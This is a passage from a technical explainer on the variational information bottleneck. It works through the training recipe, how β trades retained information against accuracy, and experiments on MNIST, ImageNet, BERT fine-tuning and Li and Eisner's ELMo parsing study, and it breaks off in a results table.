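If μ = 1.5, σ = 0.5 and the draw is ε = −0.8, then z = 1.1. If the decoder's loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to z, a larger z would improve the prediction. The loss gradient is then −0.3 for μ and (−0.3)(−0.8) = 0.24 for σ. The KL term adds μ = 1.5 and σ − 1/σ = −1.5, each multiplied by β. At β = 0.1 the totals are −0.15 and 0.09, so gradient descent moves the mean further from zero and reduces the noise. At β = 0.3 the totals are 0.15 and −0.21, so it moves the mean towards zero and adds noise.

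One draw per input gives a gradient estimate that is right on average. Kingma and Welling found that a single draw was enough with batches of about 100 inputs. Li and Eisner used batches of 20 sentences and averaged over five draws.

### One training step on a frozen model

For a pretrained model, the hidden state h again replaces x. Tavakoli and Bose also show that if the hidden state is a fixed function of the input, then I(Z;X) = I(Z;H), so limiting what the code keeps about the hidden state equally limits what it keeps about the original sentence or recording.

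1. Run the frozen model on a batch of inputs and read off the hidden state h for each.
2. Feed h to the small encoder to get μ and σ for every dimension of the code.
3. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution and set z = μ + σε.
4. Feed z to the decoder and compute the task loss, −ln q(y|z), for the correct label y.
5. Compute the information loss, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).
6. Average both losses over the batch, multiply the information loss by β and add them.
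7. Compute the gradient of the total and update the encoder and the decoder. Leave the pretrained model as it is.

The trained parts are small. In Mohebbi and colleagues' speech experiments, the encoder has two layers as wide as the hidden state, followed by one output layer for the means and one for the variances, with 16 to 256 dimensions each. The decoder is a single linear layer with 32 outputs for the characters of a transcript, 4 for emotions or 24 for speakers. They also learn a weighted average over the layers of the speech model, which supplies the h in step 1. They raise β gradually during training, and after training they use the mean μ as the code instead of a random sample. Li and Eisner's encoder has one hidden layer, and their decoder is a complete parser. On a single graphics processor, a pass through 10,000 sentences took 100 seconds.

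A standard deviation must be positive, so the network's raw output has to be transformed. Alemi and colleagues pass it through a smooth function that is always above zero, while Li and Eisner square it and treat the result as the variance. Both normally make the noise independent across dimensions. Li and Eisner also tried correlated noise, but found that training was numerically unstable.

The recipe works on any vector that a network computes. Alemi and colleagues applied it to 1,536 numbers from the second-to-last layer of a trained image classifier. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) compares networks trained under different learning rules by fitting a bottleneck to the last hidden layer of each after training. *VIB-Probe* (2026) applies the recipe to models that describe images. It compresses the outputs of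 individual attention heads, the units that pass information between positions, and uses the compressed code to detect descriptions of things that are not in the image.

### Codes made of tags

A code can also be one of k tags, which sorts words into k categories learned in training. Li and Eisner tried 32, 64 and 128. The encoder outputs k probabilities p for each word, r is a table of k probabilities, and the KL divergence is Σ p ln (p/r). If there are four tags, r is uniform and the encoder gives a word the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.446 nats, or 0.64 bits. Unlike a Gaussian code, a tag can carry only a fixed maximum amount of information, which is 6 bits when there are 64 tags.

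The difficulty is again the draw. No formula like μ + σε produces a tag, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen tag as it was or replaces it with a different one. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, begin with an older way to draw from a list of probabilities π₁ to π_k. For each tag, draw a number u between 0 and 1, compute g = −ln(−ln u), and choose the tag with the largest ln π + g. This is an exact draw, and the randomness now sits outside the network, but picking the largest value still blocks the gradient. Jang and colleagues therefore replace the choice with a set of weights:

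wᵢ = exp((ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how close the weights come to selecting a single tag. Suppose the tag probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three values of g are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The exact draw is the second tag, which wins narrowly. At τ = 5 the weights are 0.374, 0.390 and 0.236, which is far from selecting one tag. At τ = 0.5 they are 0.396, 0.600 and 0.004, and as τ approaches zero they approach 0, 1 and 0. A low temperature brings the weights closer to a real tag but makes the gradients erratic. Li and Eisner start at 5, lower the temperature by about 10% after each pass through the data until it reaches 0.5, and switch to exact draws for testing.

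*The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same relaxation independently. It notes that the gradients have low variance but are biased with respect to the original problem with discrete tags. In a bottleneck, soft weights such as 0.396, 0.600 and 0.004 can also reveal more about a word than the winning tag does, while the KL sum counts only the information in the tag. Jang and colleagues note in their own setting that the training loss is no longer a strict bound when the samples are not discrete. Drawing discrete tags at test time restores the upper bound, provided that the rate and the cross-entropy are measured on those draws. Jang and colleagues also offer a variant that passes a discrete tag to the decoder during training and uses the soft weights only to compute the gradient.

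### No access to the label

Alemi and colleagues assume that the code is independent of the label given the input, or p(z|x,y) = p(z|x). Without this restriction, the encoder could copy the label into the code, and accurate predictions would not be evidence about the representation. The restriction is easy to satisfy for a frozen model, because the encoder's only input for each word is that word's vector, h. The labels still affect the encoder's weights during training, through the task loss.

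Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, point out a second independence condition. The label depends on the input only through the code if the decoder is treated as the process that really generates the label. Few joint distributions satisfy both conditions. They show that under the decoder's condition the task term is still a lower bound on I(Z;Y) even if the original assumption fails, as long as the label does not directly influence the code. The derivation above does not need the second condition, because it uses q only as an approximation to p(y|z). The code can lose some of the input's information about the label, in which case it has a higher cross-entropy.

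### Variational autoencoders and layers without noise

Much of this machinery comes from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced as a way to learn a model that generates data. It has the same Gaussian encoder, the same draw and the same KL term, but its decoder tries to rebuild the input:

L = E[−ln q(x|z)] + E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

A VIB predicts the label instead and gives the KL term an adjustable weight. Training a VAE on speech vectors rewards it for storing the speaker's voice, the background noise and anything else that helps with reconstruction, whereas training a VIB on transcripts rewards it for keeping those things only if they help to predict the words. Whether a method is a VIB depends on its error signal, not on what its decoder produces. In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026), the decoder produces an input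 for a frozen classifier, but the method is still a kind of VIB because the only error signal is that classifier's mistakes.

The two methods also give the parts different roles. In a VAE, r and the decoder make up the model of the data, and the encoder is an approximation that makes training possible. In a VIB, the encoder is the model, and r and the decoder are the approximations, so one can swap in a better r without changing the method's goal. Alemi and colleagues show that the VAE loss follows from an unsupervised bottleneck with β fixed at 1, in which the code should be informative about the data while keeping little about which particular example it came from. Both methods can suffer from posterior collapse, which *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes, in which the encoder ends up ignoring its input. In the Gaussian formula, μ is then 0 and σ is 1 for every input, so the rate is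 zero.

At the other extreme, the narrow layer of the first section has no noise. Li and Eisner use such a layer as a baseline and describe it as their own method with the variance fixed at 0. The information term is then no longer a useful measure, since every halving of an already small σ adds about 1 bit per dimension. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) concludes that in this limit only the number of dimensions forces compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that common kinds of noiseless network lose no information, much as in the earlier digit trick. Whatever the weights are, the information between input and layer is therefore infinite for continuous inputs, or constant for a finite dataset. With noise, it depends on the weights, so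 training can reduce it. The KL term is needed to maintain the noise, since Alemi and colleagues observed that σ tends towards zero when β does.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove similar results and draw a more critical conclusion. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the code, so the principle gives no reason to prefer a code that a simple classifier can read. They argue that methods like the VIB must succeed because of their departures from the principle, such as the added noise and the substitute loss, rather than the principle itself. The four-term breakdown of the loss supports part of this argument. Scrambling the code leaves H(Y|Z) and I(Z;X) unchanged, but it can raise the third term, the decoder's error. The preference for readable codes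 therefore comes from the decoder, and a different decoder trained on the same hidden states may favour a different code.

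## How the noise level trades retained content against accuracy

The compression weight β determines how much noise the encoder adds to each dimension of the code, and in one simple case we can calculate the best amount exactly. Suppose the hidden state H consists of two independent standard normal variables, s and n. The decoder has to predict s, and n is irrelevant. The decoder's prediction is a Gaussian with variance 1, so the cross-entropy is half the squared error plus a constant. The reference distribution r is standard normal in each dimension of the code.

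Including any information about n in the code would raise the KL term without improving the prediction. The best code therefore fills the dimension for n with pure noise of variance 1, which carries 0 bits and adds nothing to the KL term.

For s, let the code be z = as + σε, where a is a gain and ε is a standard normal draw. Write v = a² + σ² for the total variance of z, and u = σ²/v for the share of it that is noise. The best guess of s from z has a mean squared error of u. Averaging the KL formula over all values of s gives the loss

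L = ½u + ½β(v − ln v − 1 − ln u) + constant.

The expression v − ln v is smallest at v = 1, where the code has the same overall variance as r. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives ½ − β/(2u) = 0, so u = β. The noise variance is therefore β, the squared gain is 1 − β, and the code carries ½ log₂(1/β) bits about s. When β is 1 or larger, the gain is zero and the code is pure noise.

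We now add a second target, equal to half of another independent standard normal feature t. Halving the target divides its squared errors by four, so the best noise variance for t is 4β instead of β, again capped at 1.

| β | Noise variance for s | Bits about s | Squared error in s | Bits about t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
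| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A single β produces a different noise level in each dimension, depending on how much that dimension helps the decoder. Each extra bit about s cuts the squared error to a quarter of its previous value, so the first bit removes 0.75 of the original error and the second only 0.19. Compression removes weakly useful features first. At β = 0.25 the code contains nothing about t, although t is relevant and the hidden state contains it exactly. A feature's absence from a compressed code may therefore mean only that including it would have reduced the error by less than the penalty for encoding it.

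The same β can compress the code strongly in one experiment and weakly in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the target. If s were recorded in units half as large, its values would double, its squared errors would quadruple, and the code would collapse at β = 4 instead of β = 1.

The exact bottleneck behaves similarly when the input and the target are jointly Gaussian. In the formula Tavakoli and Bose give, the informative directions of the input are the same at every β, and only the gain on each one changes. If a direction has correlation c with its part of the target, its gain falls to zero when β reaches c². This happens at β = 0.81 for a direction with correlation 0.9 and at β = 0.09 for one with correlation 0.3. At β = 0.05, the code keeps 3.17 bits about the first direction and 0.46 bits about the second.

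### The information curve

Researchers often plot the trade-off with I(Z;X), the information kept about the input, on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y), the information kept about the label, on the vertical axis. Each code Z is one point. By the data processing inequality, no point can lie above the diagonal or above the horizontal line at I(X;Y). The information curve shows the highest I(Z;Y) that any code can reach at each value of I(Z;X).

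For a single Gaussian feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, the first bit kept about the feature gives 0.67 bits about the target. The second adds 0.35 bits and the third 0.12, and the total cannot exceed 1.20. The curve of I(Z;Y) against I(Z;X) therefore starts steeply and flattens out. Minimising −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X) selects the point where the slope equals β, since beyond it the penalty for keeping more about the input grows faster than the information gained about the target. The slope is steepest at the left end, where it is 0.81, so when β reaches that value the optimal representation keeps no information about the feature.

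A plot for a trained VIB has to use the two variational bounds instead of the true quantities. On data the decoder was not trained on, a plotted point therefore lies below and to the right of the code's true position.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their encoder passed the 784 pixel values through two layers of 1,024 units and produced 256 means and 256 standard deviations. The decoder was a single linear layer with ten outputs. They trained the networks for 200 passes through the data and used no other regularisation.

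At β = 0.001, the VIB misclassified 1.13% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.38% for an equivalent network without the bottleneck. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave 1.34%. The best previously published result for another technique on this kind of network was 1.17%, or four more errors than the VIB. Alemi and colleagues did not claim to have found the best regulariser.

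The best results came at values of β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the rate was about 10 to 100 bits. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so these codes carried several times more information than the label requires. When β was very small, the code had almost no noise and the network overfitted. As the code kept more information about the input, I(Z;X), its information about the label, I(Z;Y), continued to rise for the training images but not necessarily for the test images. The error rate rose sharply above about β = 0.01.

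Alemi and colleagues refitted the model with a two-dimensional code to see the effect of the noise, and drew the encoder's distribution for each of 1,000 test images as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped heavily, but those for different digits were still mostly distinct. A reader could usually tell from the code that an image showed a 3, but not which 3 it was. At a higher β, all the ellipses lay on top of one another, and the code retained essentially no information about the digit.

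The experiment on a pretrained image classifier is closer to how bottlenecks are used on language and speech models. It used the classifier's hidden state to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With β = 0.01, the code kept about 45 bits per photograph and reached 80.12% accuracy. With β = 0, it kept over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%, and a version without noise reached 78.75%. The classifier's own final layer reached 80.4%, so the bottleneck discarded nearly all of the measured information while its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower.

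### Collapse

With the exact objective, an empty code, meaning one that ignores its input, is always optimal once β reaches 1. I(Z;Y) can never exceed I(Z;X), so the loss −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X) is then at least zero, and an empty code achieves zero.

On MNIST, accuracy began to fall at a β of about 0.01, a hundredth of the previous value. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the rate falling below 3.32 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten classes. That explains the errors but not why the rate fell. At β = 0.01, a rate of 10 bits (6.9 nats) adds only 0.07 to the loss, whereas knowing the digit lowers the cross-entropy by up to 2.30. A nearly empty code cannot minimize this loss, so training probably failed to find a better one. The two-dimensional code still worked at β = 0.1, which also suggests that the threshold depends on the set-up.

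Tavakoli and Bose studied the decline in more detail. They trained image networks with a VIB from scratch, using 5,000 images per dataset and ten runs at each of eight values of β. CIFAR-10, the harder of the two datasets below, consists of small photographs in ten categories.

| β | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rate (bits) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 21.1 | 58.0% | 30.0 |
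| 0.036 | 94.5% | 8.9 | 54.2% | 9.3 |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 5.5 | 41.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 4.2 | 26.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 2.7 | 10.3% | 0.0 |

Initial cuts to the rate reduce accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, removing more than half of the rate lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where the evidence for each class is weaker, accuracy fell sooner and reached chance at β = 0.5. The point at which accuracy collapses can also vary by chance between training runs. When Tavakoli and Bose trained one VIB on four datasets together, the 95% interval for accuracy across runs at β = 0.259 was ±7 percentage points.

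Training from scratch was compared with a two-stage method, which trains an ordinary network without any penalty, freezes it, and then fits a small noisy encoder and a decoder to its ten class probabilities for each β. At β = 0.5, the two-stage method kept 29.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance. However, adding up the published test figures gives a loss of 2.300 for the two-stage code and 2.304 for the collapsed one, so useful and empty codes can have nearly the same loss near the point of collapse. The difference was larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At β = 0.259, the two-stage method had a loss of 1.97 and 63% accuracy, while training from scratch had a loss of 2.15 and 27% accuracy, which means it missed a substantially better code.

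The two methods also kept different amounts of information at the same β. At β = 0.005, the average rates over four datasets were 19.7 bits with two stages and 27.4 bits without. A fair comparison of two codes therefore has to match their measured rates rather than their values of β.

### Why compression can raise accuracy on new data

The bottlenecks on MNIST and ImageNet improved accuracy on new images, even though, by the data processing inequality, compression can't add information about the label. This happened because training uses a finite sample, in which irrelevant features partly match the labels by chance. The squared correlation between a feature and an unrelated label averages about 0.005 with 200 examples and about 0.0002 with 6,000. These averages are small, but in a hidden state with hundreds of coordinates, some correlations are likely to be larger. A bottleneck drops weak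 features first, so it tends to remove accidental patterns before strong genuine ones. This should help most when data are scarce, though it will sometimes remove a weak feature that was genuine.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) ran an early test on a language model in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. They adapted BERT by fine-tuning, then the standard method, which continues training a pretrained model on the task itself. They put a bottleneck between BERT's sentence vector and the classifier and trained BERT, the bottleneck and the classifier together, raising β after each pass through the data. BERT could therefore change to suit the bottleneck, whereas an analysis of its representations would keep it frozen.

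The experiments varied the number of training examples on four tasks. In SNLI and MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In IMDB and Yelp, it judges how favourable a review is. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Ordinary BERT, 200 examples | Gain at 200 | Gain at 1,000 | Gain at 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
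| SNLI | 58.70% | +2.72 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| MNLI | 49.93% | +3.65 | +1.20 | +1.11 |
| IMDB | 78.96% | +4.09 | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Yelp | 41.60% | +0.70 | +1.26 | −0.52 |

The gains mostly shrank as the data grew, as expected from the explanation. Repeated runs of ordinary BERT with 200 examples had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.9 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence individually. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also plotted the loss against β on three other small datasets. At low β, the loss on held-out examples was well above the training loss, a sign of overfitting. The gap narrowed as β increased, until both losses rose sharply because the code no longer held enough information to separate the classes.

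The noise accounted for only part of the improvement. On RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary BERT trained on 2,500 examples reached 67.9% accuracy, and the full method reached 70.5%. Setting β to 0 keeps the method's extra layer and narrower vector but removes the information penalty, and so any reason to add noise. This version reached 69.6%, about two-thirds of the full gain. On a task of scoring how similar two sentences are, four-fifths of the improvement in correlation remained at β = 0.

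The bottleneck also helped on data from other sources. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained on 6,000 SNLI examples and tested on 15 sets of sentence pairs. Accuracy rose on 13 of them, and the average gain was 5.5 points. They suggest that superficial clues, such as wording in one sentence that gives away the label, are redundant once the model has learned the real task, so the penalty removes them. But they chose β and the size of the code separately for each test set, using labelled examples from it, so one should expect a smaller gain on data from a source with no labelled examples available for tuning.

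Later work on images found a similar benefit with small samples. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* classifies pictures of blood cells by type, adding to the usual KL term a second term that penalises variation among codes within the same class. The second term is needed because a single β controls the total information but does not separately control how much of it distinguishes classes and how much describes individuals within a class. Accuracy, averaged equally over the classes, rose from 63.5% to 72.2% with 1% of the training data, but only from 92.9% to 94.5% with all of it. With four examples per class the gain was 3.4 points, so the benefit did not grow steadily as the data shrank. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) extends the method to larger language models, adding a variational penalty when fine-tuning models that write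 code to stop them from memorising details of the training examples.

Compression does not always help. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) tested a VIB on a model that controls a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. The KL penalty on each visual vector lowered the success rate. Passing on only a small number of visual vectors, and letting the instruction determine their content, instead raised it from 83.2% to 97.0%. Combining this restriction with the VIB gave a lower success rate than the restriction alone. Precise control may depend on fine visual detail that noise blurs.

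### Labels that the input determines

In the Gaussian example, raising β smoothly takes the code from precise to carrying no information. For many classification tasks, the exact bottleneck does not change smoothly in this way. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, studied the case where the label is a function of the input, as when every image shows one definite digit. The label is also a function of the input in any training set where no input appears twice with different labels.

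The information curve then consists of two straight lines, one along the diagonal up to the label's entropy H(Y) and a flat one from there on. Codes can reach every point on the diagonal if they contain the correct label with probability α and are otherwise blank. For ten equally common digits and α = 0.5, such a code carries 1.66 bits about the digit and the same 1.66 bits about the image, since it contains nothing else.

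As a result, sweeping β does not trace the curve. Along the diagonal, I(Z;Y) equals I(Z;X), so the loss is −(1 − β)I(Z;X). For every β strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at the corner, where the code contains the whole label and nothing more, so all values in that range should give the same solution. At β = 1 all points on the diagonal tie, and at β = 0 all points on the flat part tie.

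In the Gaussian example, s is also a function of H, but the code changed gradually with β because the decoder's variance was fixed at 1, so reducing an already small error gained almost nothing. If the decoder could learn its variance, the loss would be ½(1 − β) ln u plus a constant. The code would then become ever more precise at any β below 1, and the smooth trade-off would disappear.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with a two-dimensional code, a fixed noise level and an estimate of I(Z;X) different from the VIB's. They found three kinds of solution. At β = 0 the code kept about 11.5 bits. For small positive β it jumped to the corner, where it kept 3.32 bits and formed one tight cluster per digit. Above β ≈ 0.45 it kept no information. In theory the drop to zero should come at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details such as the optimiser and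 the limited range of codes the network can produce.

The rates that Tavakoli and Bose measured for MNIST decline gradually, but their codes neither predict the digit perfectly nor reach the exact optimum. Tavakoli and Bose also prove, for a small problem with a noisy binary label, that no Gaussian code is optimal over a wide range of β, because the best noise for that problem flips a bit. A smooth series of VIB results is therefore compatible with an exact curve that has a sharp corner, and the properties of the intermediate codes may result from the approximation.

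The remedy that Kolchinsky and colleagues propose is to square the penalty:

L = −I(Z;Y) + β I(Z;X)².

The squared penalty penalizes each additional bit more than the one before. On the diagonal, with information in nats, the loss is lowest at I(Z;X) = 1/(2β), or at the corner if I(Z;X) is smaller there. For ten digits, the best point is 1 nat at β = 0.5 and half a nat at β = 1. On any information curve, each positive β has one best point, so varying β can recover the parts of the curve that the ordinary penalty skips. In the MNIST experiment, the squared penalty produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

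A second difficulty, which squaring the penalty doesn't solve, is that trivial codes lie on the curve. The code that is blank half the time drops information at random rather than grouping similar digits such as 4 and 9, yet no code with 1.66 bits about the image can predict the digit better by this measure. At β = 0.5, one run found three clusters (the digit 1, the digit 7 and all the others), but other runs grouped the digits differently. A code's position on the curve therefore doesn't show that its categories are meaningful. If nouns and proper names share a cluster in a compressed code of word vectors, researchers need further evidence, such as the same grouping in repeated runs, before concluding that the cluster is meaningful.

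Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017 that each successive layer of a network compresses the input further and loses some information about the label in exchange. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if the network makes no errors, later layers cannot lose information about the label. The last layer must contain all H(Y) bits about it, and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must contain at least as much. All the layers therefore hold the same amount of information about the label, though later ones can hold less about the input.

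These results weaken only slightly when the label is almost a function of the input. If the label departs from determinism by a small amount ε, the best codes for all β between 0 and 1 stay within a distance of order −ε ln ε of the corner. Many linguistic labels are nearly deterministic, since there is usually little doubt about a word's part of speech in a given sentence or about the transcript of a clear recording.

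## What a bottleneck trained on parsing keeps from word embeddings

Li and Eisner were the first to use a VIB to study what a pretrained language model's vectors contain about syntax, and their study won a best paper award at EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019. Their label was the dependency parse of a sentence, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "Critics praised the play", the root is "praised", "critics" depends on it as subject, "play" depends on it as object, and "the" depends on "play" as determiner. The tree would be the same if the critics had praised the film, so keeping the difference between a play and a film would do little to help a bottleneck predict parses.

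### One encoder for each word, one parser for the sentence

The sentences and their parses came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of hand-annotated texts that uses the same labels across languages. Li and Eisner chose Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and kept only sentences of up to 30 words. The annotated texts ranged from 98,000 words and punctuation marks for Russian to 549,000 for Spanish. They kept ELMo frozen because they wanted to find out what information its vectors already contained, and fine-tuning would have added more.

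ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 computes a word's vector from its spelling alone, and layers 1 and 2 mix in the rest of the sentence. The encoder compresses one word's layer 1 or layer 2 vector without using the other words' vectors. Compressing the whole sentence together would also have been feasible, but it would not have shown what each vector contributes.

The decoder is a biaffine parser, a design that Timothy Dozat and Christopher Manning published in 2016. It reads the sequence of codes in both directions with a recurrent network, then scores every possible link between two words. The probability of a tree is proportional to the exponential of its total score, and at test time the parser returns the tree with the highest total. Because the parser combines the codes of neighbouring words, the code for "play" can leave out anything the parser can infer from the code for "the" just before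 it.

### Information from the word and from its context

A contextual vector for one word can describe the next word, and a useful code might then be mostly about the neighbours. To discourage this, Li and Eisner added a third term to the loss:

γ Σ I(Zᵢ;X|Wᵢ),

where Zᵢ is the code of word i, X is the sentence and Wᵢ is the word's layer 0 vector. The term counts what the code contains about the sentence beyond what the word's own spelling gives away. A code can still use context to separate the noun "play" from the verb, but each such distinction adds to the loss.

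The exact term is as hard to compute as the other two, so a second encoder provides an upper bound. It takes the layer 0 vector and is trained to match the code distribution that the main encoder produces from the contextual vector. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Suppose "play" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, and in one dimension the main encoder gives the noun a mean of 1 and the verb a mean of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second encoder gets the same input in both cases, so it must output the same distribution. Its best Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.25, which leaves a divergence of 0.80 nats. This is slightly above the true contextual information, which is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. For a word whose code never changes with context, the penalty can fall to zero.

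Even without the extra term (γ = 0), the codes were mostly about the word itself, with contextual information making up about 3.5 of roughly 50 nats per word. Raising γ changed little, and in the later experiments Li and Eisner set it equal to β. They thought the term might matter more for BERT.

The 3.5 nats are still far more than part of speech requires. In the English data, part of speech has an entropy of 2.49 nats, which falls to 0.22 once the word's form is known. Either the remaining contextual information concerns other things, such as the word's grammatical role or its neighbours, or the bound is loose.

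### Part of speech without part-of-speech labels

Li and Eisner next tested whether the codes had kept information about parts of speech. They froze the trained encoder and fitted a new decoder to predict each word's part of speech from its code alone. The entropy of the part of speech minus the new decoder's cross-entropy estimates how much of this information the code retains. Discrete codes with 64 possible tags and β = 0.001 retained an average of 71% across the nine languages. With layer 1 as input, the figure ranged from 60% for Chinese to 78% for French and Italian. In English it was 76%, or 1.89 of 2.49 nats.

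Neither ELMo nor the bottleneck was trained on part-of-speech labels, but the bottleneck was trained on dependency relation labels, which carry much of the same information. The dependent word in a determiner relation is nearly always a determiner, and the dependent word in an adjectival modifier relation is nearly always an adjective. The result therefore shows that word classes help predict the relations, which is less surprising than if the classes had emerged without any grammatical supervision.

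One possible reason for the missing 29% is that some distinctions don't matter to the parser. Li and Eisner plotted the original ELMo vectors and the continuous codes with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in a two-dimensional plot. The ELMo vectors formed groups with blurred edges. At moderate compression, the codes formed clear clusters that mostly matched the parts of speech, except that common and proper nouns overlapped. Both kinds of noun can be the subject or object of a verb and can follow determiners and adjectives, as in "The Daily Tribune", so the parser has little need to tell them apart. At β = 1, the codes held almost no information and the clusters disappeared.

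Merging the nouns probably explains only a small part of the loss. If 18% of English words were common nouns and 6% were proper nouns, losing the distinction would remove 0.14 nats, less than a quarter of the 0.59 nats that are missing. Random sampling of the tags removes some more. The measurement is also made on one code at a time, while the parser uses all of them, so the full sequence may contain part-of-speech information that no single word's code does.

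For English, Li and Eisner also plotted the error in predicting part of speech as they varied the compression. The curve was U-shaped, with its minimum at β = 0.01. Stronger compression removed information about the part of speech, and weaker compression left detail that the new decoder could overfit.

The codes also retained distinctions that the part-of-speech labels don't make. A classifier could tell from the compressed code of an English verb whether the verb was transitive, with an accuracy of 0.87. How good that is depends on how common each class is, since always answering "transitive" would score 0.70 if 70% of the verbs were transitive. It is plausible that the codes would keep transitivity, because a parser has to decide whether to look for an object. Noun number and verb tense could also be recovered over most of the range of compression.

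### Word stems

A discrete code with 64 tags cannot distinguish thousands of words, but a continuous code with 256 dimensions could in principle, so Li and Eisner tested whether compression removed the information that identifies a word. They trained a small neural network to predict a word's stem from the mean of its code. "Player" and "buyer" have similar syntactic roles, so a successful bottleneck should give them similar codes, making it hard to recover the stems "play" and "buy".

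With light compression, the network predicted the wrong stem for fewer than 15% of English words. At β = 0.01, the error rate rose to 66% for layer 1 and 89% for layer 2. The eight other languages showed the same pattern, with layer 1 error rising from 21–39% at β = 0.0001 to 67–95% at β = 0.01.

Li and Eisner conclude that moderate and heavy compression remove semantic information. The experiment shows only that the exact stem becomes hard to recover. A code could lose the difference between "player" and "buyer" and still mark both as people. The network still predicted 34% of English stems correctly from layer 1, but this does not necessarily mean that compression failed. A few very common words such as "the", "of" and "to" make up a large share of English text, and a parser may need the exact preposition to attach it correctly.

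The two error rates for English don't establish that layer 2 holds less about word identity than layer 1, because they come from codes with the same β but not the same rate. Newer evidence does point in a similar direction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used ordinary probes on modern language models and found that word identity is strongly encoded in early layers and becomes less accessible in later ones, while inflection stays readable throughout.

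### Word classes appear one by one

How does the set of discrete tags change as the penalty on information is relaxed? Li and Eisner used deterministic annealing, a procedure that starts with strong compression and lowers β in steps:

1. Put every word in a single cluster.
2. Replace each cluster with two near-identical copies, dividing each word's probability between them almost evenly.
3. Lower β and train until the clusters settle.
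4. Merge any two copies that have not moved apart, which here means that no word's probabilities for the two differ by more than 0.01.
5. Repeat from step 2.

At high β, the copies converge again because the gain in parsing accuracy does not justify the extra information. At lower β, they separate, and the successive splits form a tree. In English, the top of the tree separated nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs. Lower levels had clusters for possessive pronouns ("his", "my", "their"), subject pronouns ("I", "they", "we"), object pronouns ("them", "him"), words such as "yourself" and "herself", and question words ("why", "which", "who").

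The distinctions that are most useful per nat tend to appear first, so the tree roughly ranks distinctions by how much they help the parser. Separating nouns from verbs affects nearly every sentence, but telling "they" from "them" helps only when a sentence contains pronouns. In places the tree is also finer than the usual labels, since Universal Dependencies has a single part of speech for most pronouns. These finer divisions, like the overlap between the two kinds of noun, reflect a grouping suited to parsing, which may differ from a grammarian's.

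### Does the compressed code parse better?

Parsing would suffer if the bottleneck had discarded syntax along with the stems. Li and Eisner compared the bottleneck with three alternatives: the full ELMo vectors of 1,024 numbers, a reduction to 256 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), and a noise-free network with the same architecture as the VIB encoder and the same 256 dimensions. They retrained the parser for each and chose β separately for each language on held-out data. The table gives the results for ELMo's layer 1 as labelled attachment scores, the percentage of words that the parser links to the right word with the right relation.

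| Language | Uncompressed | PCA | Noise-free network | VIB | VIB minus noise-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 | +2.0 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 75.4 | +2.0 |
| English | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 | +1.2 |
| French | 78.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 | +1.2 |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | −0.5 |
| Italian | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | +1.5 |
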